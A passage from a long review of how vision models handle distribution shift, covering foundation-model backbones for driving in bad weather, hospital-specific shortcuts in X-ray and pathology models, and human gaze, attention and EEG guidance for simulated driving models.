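The results depend on the image generator. Wang and colleagues describe its changes to the geometry as negligible, but a generator can add snow that leaves the car ahead visible, when real snow might hide it. Appearance is also only part of what makes driving hard. On a separate set of difficult scenes, DINOv3 scored about the same as training on other styles for two of the three planners (30.4 against 30.2 for LTF, and 46.7 against 46.8 for GTRS-Dense).

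### Foundation models for road scenes

Results on real bad weather also favour foundation models as the backbone, the part of a system that turns an image into a representation. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze several foundation models and inserted small trainable modules between their layers, a method they call Rein-G. The modules adjust the features for segmentation and increase the number of weights by only about 1%.

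After training on Cityscapes, Rein-G scored 77.6% on ACDC's test images, compared with 67.2% for HGFormer, an earlier method. The gap was largest at night, when Rein-G scored 70.6% and HGFormer scored 52.7%.

In the corruption test, by contrast, the two methods were almost equal on average at the highest severity, at 60.0% and 59.4%. Rein-G did better than HGFormer on compression damage and artificial fog, but worse on three kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise, Rein-G scored only 6.2%, while HGFormer scored 27.2%.

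Wei and colleagues also compared Rein-G with fine-tuning the whole backbone and with freezing it. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC's validation images after training on Cityscapes. EVA02 and Radio are two other foundation models.

| Backbone | Fine-tuned | Frozen | Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 63.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
| EVA02 (large) | 69.4% | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| Radio (giant) | 70.9% | 64.1% | 72.2% |
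| DINOv2 (large) | 68.9% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| DINOv2 (giant) | 69.0% | 71.3% | 72.5% |

Freezing beat fine-tuning only for DINOv2, so the success of frozen DINOv3 in *The Constant Eye* may not extend to other foundation models. Freezing probably didn't beat fine-tuning for CLIP because CLIP is trained to match whole images to captions, which rarely requires encoding exactly where each object is.

Foundation models are often larger than older backbones, which could explain some of their advantage. *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with DeiT, an ordinary vision transformer, in systems with the same number of weights. After training on Cityscapes, DINOv2 averaged 66.2% on ACDC and DeiT 47.0%, and at night they scored 49.9% and 28.1%. Because the systems were the same size, the gap is probably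 due to DINOv2's broader pretraining.

A car's computer may be too small to run the largest models, so developers often distil them into smaller ones. Lv and colleagues found that ordinary distillation from a large DINOv2 raised DeiT's average only to 54.3%, which closed less than 40% of the gap to a DINOv2 of the same size. They attribute this to a conflict between copying the teacher's general features and fitting the labels of the training street scenes. Their method separates the two by first training the student to copy the features, then freezing it and training only the part that produces the labels. For students that weren't foundation models, this beat existing distillation methods by 10.6% on average.

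### When DINOv2 did not win

Smith and Ferrie (2026) report in *U-SEG* that foundation models, including some based on DINOv2, also dominated the rankings in BRAVO, a 2024 challenge that tested the reliability of road-scene segmentation. The challenge covered bad weather, unfamiliar objects and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Smith and Ferrie, who co-wrote the challenge's results paper with others, expected the same pattern in their own experiments.

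In Smith and Ferrie's tests, DINOv2 showed no clear advantage over ResNet-50, a much older network. On Cityscapes, DINOv2 reached an mIoU of 75.2%, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50. It was further behind on panoptic segmentation (55.7 against 62.1), which also requires separating individual objects, such as two adjacent cars. On VIPER, a set of computer-generated street scenes, DINOv2 had a higher mIoU (73.8% against 69.1%) but scored slightly lower on panoptic segmentation. When models were trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other, DINOv2 again showed no clear advantage.

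Smith and Ferrie tried training for longer, starting from different pretrained weights and freezing most of DINOv2, but none of these changes helped. They conclude that the main cause is the lack of variety in Cityscapes and VIPER, because a smaller DINOv2 easily beat ResNet-50 on ADE20K, which has more varied images.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also trained DINOv2 on Cityscapes, with the same type of segmentation network on top, and got strong results on ACDC. Their DINOv2 was larger. Smith and Ferrie also based their training settings as far as possible on those of an earlier system built around other backbones, which may have put DINOv2 at a disadvantage, and they acknowledge that they had difficulty training it.

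The results also conflict less than they seem to, because most of Smith and Ferrie's figures are for familiar kinds of street, whereas ACDC tests unfamiliar weather. A backbone can be slightly worse in sunshine but much better in snow. Smith and Ferrie's results across datasets are still evidence that a foundation model doesn't guarantee robustness. Even so, a driving model trained on human data should have to beat both a frozen DINOv3 and an ordinary network.

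### The missing human baseline

None of these benchmark experiments measured people under the same conditions. People labelled the ACDC images, but they could consult the surrounding video and a clear-weather picture of the same place. Their labels therefore record what was on the road, which may be more than a person could have recognised in the fog. The human paths in navdream come from the original drives, before the images were repainted with snow.

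People drive with their eyes, as Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has pointed out in defense of relying on cameras, according to Jalopnik, but they drive worse when they can't see well. *The role of ambient light level in fatal crashes* (Sullivan and Flannagan, 2002) compared the same hours of the day just before and after the clocks changed, when traffic is similar but light levels differ. In some situations, the risk of a fatal pedestrian crash was up to seven times higher in darkness.

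Rain has a smaller effect. In *A temporal analysis of rain-related crash risk* (1993), Andrey and Yagar found that the risk of an accident in two Canadian cities was about 70% higher during rain. The risk returned to normal once the rain stopped, even though the roads were still wet, which suggests that poor visibility caused much of the increase.

Studies disagree about whether fog makes people drive faster or slower. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, found that people in a driving simulator underestimated their speed in fog and drove faster. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) argued in *Foggy perception slows us down* that this simulated fog was unrealistic because it reduced contrast equally at all distances. When they made distant objects fainter than near ones, as real fog does, people overestimated their speed and slowed down.

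These studies measure crashes and speed, so their results can't be converted into an mIoU or a navdream score. A direct comparison would require showing people the same camera images for a limited time and asking them, for example, whether there is a vehicle ahead. LTF's fall from 84.5 to 76.0 shows that the planner is sensitive to appearance, but we won't know whether it is more sensitive than a person until someone makes this comparison.

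## How medical imaging models fail at new hospitals

A hospital's equipment and practices affect how its images look. Because some hospitals see far more of a disease than others, these visual differences can be a very good clue to the diagnosis. A model can then learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and this shortcut may fail at a new hospital. The usual check is external validation, which means testing a medical model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data.

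### How an image gives away its hospital

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. Laboratories differ in their dye concentrations, staining procedures, tissue preparation and scanners. These differences shift the colours of the scanned slide and can alter the shapes visible in it, according to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*.

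Chest X-rays also contain clues to where they were taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to identify the source of a chest X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 99.98% from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 95.6% from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 could each identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

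A signature becomes a useful shortcut when it correlates with the label. In these collections, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Patient mix explains some of this difference, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to move, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

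Moving a model to a new hospital can involve several kinds of distribution shift at once. A different scanner causes covariate shift, sicker patients cause label shift, and a looser definition of pneumonia causes concept shift.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues measured pneumonia detection by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

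A pneumonia model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, because about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, this ranking orders them correctly about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). About 25% of the time, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is about 0.86.

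The model's score of 0.931 was a poor guide to how well it read X-rays. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance within either of the hospitals it was trained on.

To test whether the shortcut also did harm, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on the combined set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on the combined set but only 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the misleading scores. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

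Training and using a model at the same hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones every time. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

Many developers of early COVID-19 detectors took their positive and negative images from entirely separate sources, which gave the models an even stronger shortcut. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers took their images without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

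In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt COVID-19 detectors of this kind using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative images from NIH. The detectors did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

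The researchers then edited images to see what the models relied on. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of another image, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These edits show that the cues affected the output, which a map of the regions a model treats as important can't show by itself.

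Differences in labelling could also have explained the drop in performance, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients might have had clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

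External validation can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. In this case, patient position differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both datasets, so a model could use it and still pass the external test. Careful data collection helps, but checking for one shortcut can't rule out others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public X-ray collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, including the one that supplied the positive Spanish images.

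### The Robustness Index

Those X-ray models were ordinary networks trained for one task. Pathology now relies on foundation models, which learn from very large collections of tissue slides, mostly without labels, and encode each slide one small patch at a time. Broad training made general vision models more robust, so one might expect the pathology models to ignore hospital signatures.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Their Robustness Index looks at the k patches whose vectors are closest to each patch's own:

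R = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same hospital

Both counts are totals over all the patches, and the researchers set k to 50. Here is a small example with k = 4, where the letters stand for hospitals.

| Patch | Four nearest neighbours | Same cancer type | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, A | Breast A, colon A, liver A, breast B | 2 | 3 |
| Colon, B | Colon B, breast B, colon A, lung B | 2 | 3 |
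| Breast, B | Breast B, breast A, breast A, colon B | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 8 |

The index is 7 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.88, so which patches lie close together depends slightly more on the hospital than on the cancer type. A neighbour that matches in both hospital and cancer type adds one to each total.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest at 0.74, below the older Phikon's 0.84. But even a model that placed patches at random would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as a hospital (about 21% in each case). Interpreting the index therefore also requires a measure of how well the model recognises the disease.

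Linear probes on the ten models' representations identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, they identified the hospital correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. Even for Virchow2, they identified the hospital more accurately (95.7%) than the cancer type (78.6%). The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because some patches may not contain enough information to reveal the cancer type.

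A model could store the hospital in its vectors without this causing errors, so de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours. For each misclassified patch, they checked which hospitals the neighbours of the wrongly predicted class came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, which had images from all five hospitals. If hospitals had no influence, 20% of those neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. The figure was above 20% for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest neighbours.

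Logistic regression also tended to misclassify the patches that the neighbour-based classifier got wrong because of the hospital, even though logistic regression learns which entries of the vector to use and so might have avoided these errors.

### Trying to remove the signature

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models, using images of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Every model had robustness deficits, and the less robust representations could cause serious diagnostic errors. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). The models may also have differed in other ways, so this correlation does not show that data alone explains the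 higher scores.

These scores come from the PathoROB benchmark and aren't comparable with the earlier index. Virchow2, for example, scores 1.2 on the earlier index and 0.858 on PathoROB.

Two common methods reduce the hospital's influence without retraining the model. Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a reference, and batch correction adjusts the vectors to remove systematic differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that these methods considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte reported that accuracy still fell across medical centres even when both were used together.

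de Jong and colleagues suggest a reason. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the directions in the vector space that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode the disease. Suppose one hospital specialises in advanced tumours. Correcting its vectors until they look like everyone else's would remove some of the evidence that its tumours are advanced.

Changing the model itself seems to work better. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and staining. The average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Average results on three collections of other pathology tasks also improved. Fine-tuning can damage robust features, as it did in the robot experiment, but this fine-tuning was designed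 to improve robustness.

The researchers also clustered Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. They scored how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning, which used no images from these five hospitals, they were 0.01 and 0.67.

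Before fine-tuning, three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster. This suggests that much of what distinguishes one hospital's images from another's can come from the scanner. If so, replacing a hospital's scanner could cause a distribution shift even if its patients and staff stayed the same.

The results are promising, but most of the team work for Waiv, the company that developed the method, and the gains were uneven, with the original Phikon reaching only 0.63. A smaller intervention may also help. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026), Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features.

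### New slides from the same hospital

Some of the signature comes from the individual slide. In the test by de Jong and colleagues, each slide supplied ten patches, so up to nine of a patch's 50 neighbours could be from its own slide. Ebbert and Della Corte studied this effect in prostate cancer, where pathologists grade tissue by its Gleason pattern. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

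Their benchmark has nine slides from nine patients. A simple classifier learned to label patches as benign or as pattern 3, 4 or 5, training either on other patches from the same slide or only on patches from the other eight slides. The table also includes the Robustness Index from de Jong and colleagues where available.

| Model | Robustness Index | Accuracy, same slide | Accuracy, new slide | Slide correctly identified |
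|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 81.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 71.5% | 50.8% | 80.7% |
| UNI2 | 0.93 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 85.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 76.7% | 51.9% | 84.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 74.6% | 47.7% | 84.6% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 85.0% |
| HistoEncoder | – | 79.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% |

Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points on new slides. Most of the models did barely better than always answering "pattern 4", which would be right about 46% of the time based on the benchmark's patch counts. Part of the drop comes from differences in the slides' mix of patterns rather than their appearance. The mix varies widely between slides, and a classifier tested on a slide it was trained on benefits from having learned that slide's mix. Always giving each slide's most common answer would score about 55%, so this effect could account for roughly nine points of the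 drop.

Virchow2 had the highest Robustness Index and Phikon-v2 the lowest, but they were equally accurate on new slides. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, did best on new slides even though the source slide was easiest to identify from its vectors. Traces of the source slide in a model's vectors are therefore a warning sign, but their strength does not determine how badly the model will fail. With only nine slides, small differences between models mean little. All nine came from one Dutch hospital, Radboud, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models perform at a new hospital.

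### Would experts do better?

Pathologists and radiologists also learn from images produced by particular laboratories and scanners, so they might lose some accuracy on another hospital's images. Zech and colleagues and de Jong and colleagues tested only models, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

Ebbert and Della Corte cite agreement between pathologists on Gleason grading of 0.43 to 0.67 on kappa, which corrects for chance as error consistency does. This sets a noise ceiling for models, but it doesn't show whether pathologists agree less when the staining changes. Comparing models with experts doesn't show this either. Zech and colleagues mention an eye-disease model that agreed with experts on between 65.8% and 91.2% of images, depending on the outside dataset. The variation could come from the model, the experts or the difficulty of the images.

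A fair test would send neighbouring slices of the same tissue to two laboratories, then have pathologists and models diagnose the resulting slides. Both slices would have the same diagnosis, so a consistent drop in accuracy on one laboratory's slides would be due to how it prepared and scanned them. If pathologists also became less accurate, the preparation might have removed information that no model could recover. If only the models became less accurate, there would be a stronger case for making them use the features that pathologists use.

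### Frontier multimodal models on brain scans

General-purpose models that accept images and text can attempt a medical task from instructions alone, without training on one hospital's labels. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (Callaghan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could tell if two scans of the same person's brain were aligned. The MRI scan showed anatomy, and the PET scan showed where a radioactive tracer had collected. The main test had 52 aligned pairs and 52 that the researchers had shifted or rotated, so guessing would score 50%.

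OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored between 74.0% and 97.1%, depending on how the researchers displayed the scans and whether they gave examples. It did best when they laid one scan over the other and included one or two examples of misalignment. It did worst when they drew only the outlines of brain structures over the PET scan and gave no examples. In that condition it raised no false alarms but missed about half of the misaligned pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored between 50.0% and 83.7% across the same conditions.

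Two smaller models fine-tuned on the outline display were more than 98% accurate on it but did poorly on the overlaid scans. One of them, MedGemma, classified every overlaid pair as aligned. GPT-6 Astra was less accurate on the outlines (at most 87.5%) but handled both displays.

This is evidence of flexibility, but it does not measure diagnostic robustness. The models had to compare the positions of two brains, which does not require recognising disease. The researchers created the misalignments in the main test themselves, so, unlike with pneumonia, there was no link between hospital and answer for a model to exploit. They describe the task as fairly easy for people but did not measure human accuracy.

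A second test used two kinds of MRI scan from three separate studies, which makes it closer to a comparison between hospitals. Given no examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 81%, 95% and 97% on the three sets. Each set had only 22 to 32 cases, so the lowest score reflects about five errors. None of the questions asked for a diagnosis, so even a large, consistent difference would show only that the model judges alignment less well on some scans.

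## Trials of human gaze, brain signals and shape cues in driving models

In *The Constant Eye*, a frozen DINOv3 made driving planners much less sensitive to repainted scenery, without any new human data. Other researchers have tried to make driving models more robust by recording where human drivers look or how their brains respond, and using the recordings in training. The main experiments of this kind used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several artificial towns and adjustable weather. A simulator makes it easy to test a model in a town it wasn't trained on, but the results come from computer-generated streets.

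### Causal confusion and driver gaze

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network receives camera images recorded while a person drives and learns to output the driver's steering, throttle and braking. Causal confusion occurs when the network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but does not cause it.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, this light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can learn to brake when the dashboard light is on and ignore the traffic lights. When the network drives, the dashboard light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never brake. Unlike most shortcuts, this one can fail even on familiar roads, because the model's own driving changes what the camera records.

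GABRIL is a form of gaze supervision meant to prevent this. While a person drives in the simulator, an eye tracker records where on the screen they look. Software turns these points into a mask with values from 0 to 1, highest where the driver was looking. The mask also includes glances from nearby frames at reduced strength, with a glance five frames earlier or later counting about a third as much (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Later glances are useful because people often look at something just after it becomes important.

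The method then computes a map of how strongly the network's last convolutional layer responds to each part of the image, scaled so that the values add up to 1. Training minimises:

total loss = action loss + λ × gaze loss

The gaze loss is the average squared difference between the network's map and the driver's mask. Suppose an image has four regions: a traffic light, a crossing, the dashboard and the sky. If the mask is 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and the map is 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, the loss is (0.81 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.37. If the map changes to 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.05. Once trained, the model doesn't need an eye tracker.

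The driving test used ten CARLA tasks, chosen because they seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion, with 20 human demonstrations of each. GABRIL's CARLA driving score was 8.2% higher than behaviour cloning's on routes from the training data and 8.5% higher on unseen routes with other combinations of weather and lighting. The score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations. The 76% in the paper's abstract means that GABRIL's gain was 76% larger than the next best method's, which implies that method gained about 5%.

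The experiment did test unseen conditions, but the gain was almost the same on seen and unseen routes. The gaze loss may therefore have improved the model's driving in general without reducing its performance drop under distribution shift. The team trained only one driving model per method, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs.

Better evidence about causal confusion comes from 15 Atari video games, where Banayeeanzade and colleagues planted a misleading cue by displaying the player's previous action in the image. GABRIL's average gain over behaviour cloning was 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% with the planted cue. A rival method, OREO, uses no gaze and instead hides whole objects at random during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. OREO matched GABRIL in the ordinary games (13.0%) but gained only 11.3% with the planted cue.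 Gaze thus seems to help more than hiding objects when a strong misleading cue is present. The team left OREO out of the driving test because it trained too slowly.

### Guiding attention in an unseen town

Reinforcement learning trains a driving model by trial and error, using rewards and penalties instead of demonstrations. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added human gaze to this training. They recorded 600 minutes of gaze data from 20 people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, then trained a network to predict where people would look in a scene.

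The driving model has an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each region of the image. For the first 500 steps of training, an extra loss pulls these weights towards the predicted human gaze. After that, the model can change the weights freely. In the left-turn task, the finished model gave 33.5% of its attention to cars, compared with 22.0% in the predicted human gaze, so it did not simply copy that gaze.

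The researchers trained models to turn left across traffic in one town and tested them in another with bridges and a different road layout. Models with and without gaze guidance both succeeded 71% of the time in the training town. In the new town, the guided model succeeded 65% of the time and the unguided one 33%. Since both started from the same level, this looks like a gain in OOD robustness rather than in general skill. In a second task, following a car that brakes suddenly, the guided model succeeded 62% of the time in a new town and the unguided one 18%, but the guided model had also done better in training (64% against 35%). With five training runs per method and standard deviations of 27 to 48 percentage points, the size of both gains is uncertain.

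Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the guidance had to come from people by replacing the human gaze in four other tasks, in which parked or passing vehicles hide a pedestrian or a car. They replaced it with either a random mask or a class activation map, which uses a network's own activity to show which regions influenced its output. The table gives success rates on cases the models had not trained on.

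| Source of guidance | Pedestrian visible early | Pedestrian hidden | Car hidden at a junction | Car visible through gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 66% | 72% | 84% | 79% |
| Class activation maps | 63% | 63% | 83% | 77% |
| Random masks | 23% | 43% | 72% | 65% |
| None | 21% | 59% | 75% | 70% |

On average, class activation maps produced about four-fifths of the improvement that human gaze did, and the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Random masks did not help, so the location of the guidance matters, but people don't seem to be the only good source of it. Human gaze had a practical advantage because computing the activation maps roughly doubled the training time. The team did not try activation maps in the left-turn and car-following tasks.

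These models also had an easier visual problem than a real car, which has to interpret camera images. Their input was the simulator's own segmentation, in which every pixel already has the correct label, such as road or car. Fog or darkness would not change such an image. In one test, a separate network labelled ordinary simulator images instead, which introduced mistakes. The guided model succeeded 55% of the time on left turns and 57% on car following, compared with 14% and 17% for the unguided one. There is therefore evidence that AEGIS is robust to new road layouts and some labelling errors, but none that it is robust to bad weather.

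### Attention guidance without gaze

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, guided a model's attention without recording human gaze. They chose the kinds of object a driver should attend to: vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, lane markings and road edges. Software can mark those within a set distance, such as 20 metres, using positions from the simulator. During training, an extra loss penalises differences between the model's attention and the marked areas. After training, the model drives from ordinary camera images without the marks.

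The team trained CIL++, an imitation-learning model, on different amounts of data and tested it under two new kinds of weather. Models trained on 14 hours of data or less also had to drive in a town they had not seen. The table shows how often the models reached their destinations.

| Training data | Without the attention loss | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, one town | 16% | 65% |
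| 14 hours, one town | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours, several towns | 70% | 73% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its training data spanned six towns, including the test town, and its routes were more complex. Still, the pattern suggests that attention guidance helps most when the training data are too limited for the model to learn which cues matter. With 55 hours of data, the loss hardly changed how many routes the car completed, but the car drove more safely, and its infraction score (where 1 means no violations) rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

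Guidance also partly made up for a lack of variety in the training data. A model trained with the attention loss in two kinds of weather did about as well as one trained without it in four. Each kind of weather came with two hours of driving, so the second model also had twice as much data. The experiment can't separate the benefit of more kinds of weather from that of more hours.

The method still depends on human knowledge, because someone had to decide that pedestrians matter and clouds don't. But one decision covers the whole dataset, whereas gaze supervision requires recording where people look while they drive. Gaze could carry more information, since the marks treat every nearby car alike, while a driver may look at the one that is about to pull out. Porres and colleagues did not test gaze, and GABRIL used different tasks and data, so comparing their gains can't show which kind of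 guidance works better. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same drives with each kind. Until someone does this, there is little reason to assume that driving models need recorded gaze to benefit from attention guidance.

On real roads, a network would have to find the objects itself and would make mistakes. The researchers imitated these mistakes by adding artificial errors to the marks. With 14 hours of data, success fell from 79% to 71%, still far above the 41% without guidance.

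### Rewards based on brain activity

A sudden event, such as the car ahead braking hard, produces a characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this change through electrodes on the scalp. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used this response as a training signal. They recorded 20 people in a driving simulator much like the one for AEGIS, after excluding 12 others for motion sickness or lack of engagement. The response was stronger when people had to brake themselves than when the car braked for them.

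Having a person wear electrodes throughout a model's training would be impractical, so the team trained a small network to predict the response from a short sequence of images. The network classifies each sequence as likely to produce a strong or a weak response. It was right 82% of the time on held-out data, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The driving model then learns by reinforcement, and its reward at each moment includes a penalty equal to the predicted probability of a strong brain response. If the network gives a scene a probability of 0.9, the model loses 0.9 points. The model also loses 100 points for a collision, but only after it happens. The predicted brain response penalises dangerous situations before they end in a crash, so the model gets more frequent feedback.

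The researchers again tested the models in towns they had not trained in. The table shows the average driving score, out of 100, for three versions of the training.

| Source of the reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving rewards | 16 | 45 |
| Ordinary rewards and human choices between video clips | 66 | 49 |
| Ordinary rewards and predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

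In the braking task, the share of the route that the car completed rose from 23% to 85% with the predicted brain response, a gain too large to put down to chance. Another version used human choices between clips. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of short clips and picked the better driving in each, which took about ten hours. The predicted brain response did better than these human choices, but that lead is much less certain because scores for both versions varied by more than 30 points between runs. The gain in the left-turn task was also small relative to the variation.

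The comparison did not include a predictor trained on shuffled brain responses, the control that Jain and colleagues used with monkey recordings. This control matters because the predictor may mostly have learned to recognise that the car ahead is close or getting closer. A formula based on distance and speed could give a similar early warning without any EEG. The reward already contained a term for keeping a safe gap, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

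As in AEGIS, the models received perfectly labelled images, so the test covered new towns but not new weather or lighting. Zhuang and colleagues also point out that their predictor works only for the kind of scene it was trained on. A model that had to handle many kinds of scene would need brain recordings from many more of them.

### How precisely gaze can be measured

Gaze supervision works only if the recordings show what the driver was looking at. The virtual-reality headset in AEGIS tracks gaze with an accuracy of about one degree. Accurate tracking is much harder with cheaper equipment or in a moving car.

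In *Can Webcam Gaze Constrain Mesa-Objectives in Driving Models?*, Anderson, Boutar and colleagues (2026) used ordinary webcams to estimate where forty people looked as they watched clips of real driving and pressed a key when they noticed a hazard. The researchers then trained models to detect hazards with and without the gaze data. In three experiments, adding gaze raised the area under the curve by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant, even after the team made the calibration much more thorough.

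They blame the webcam's low precision. They put its error at 196 pixels, which is within the published range for the software. Half of the cars, pedestrians and other relevant objects in the clips were no more than 36 pixels wide, so the recording can't show whether someone was looking at a cyclist or at a parked car beside the cyclist.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The models received gaze as nine extra input numbers, alongside more than 500 that described the image. GABRIL instead uses gaze to change what a network learns from the image. Anderson and colleagues also haven't yet run the positive control they propose, which would feed artificial, perfectly accurate gaze into the same models. Without it, we don't know whether their models could have used good gaze data. The study is still a useful warning about small experiments, because a single early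 run showed a 7.4% improvement that disappeared when the team repeated it.

Better equipment can still be inaccurate on the road. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Engel and Flohr (2026) asked a driver wearing eye-tracking glasses to look at the number plates of other vehicles and say which vehicle they had chosen. Over 41 scenes, the glasses had an average error of 4.58°. For a car 30 metres ahead, that is about 2.4 metres, enough to place the driver's gaze on a vehicle in the next lane.

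Most of the error was a constant offset, probably because of how the glasses sat on the driver's face. Correcting for it with indoor measurements reduced the average error to 1.10°, or about 0.6 metres at the same distance, and improved accuracy in every scene. But the offset changed between sessions, so the glasses would need regular recalibration. The study involved only one driver, so the errors could differ for other people.

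Even perfect gaze measurements would not show everything a driver notices, because people can attend to things at the edge of their vision without looking at them. Drivers also look at different things in similar scenes. In the AEGIS recordings, one participant looked mainly at the car ahead and another at the roadside fence. AEGIS trains on a prediction of where most people look, which averages out some of these differences.

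### Shape and texture in road scenes

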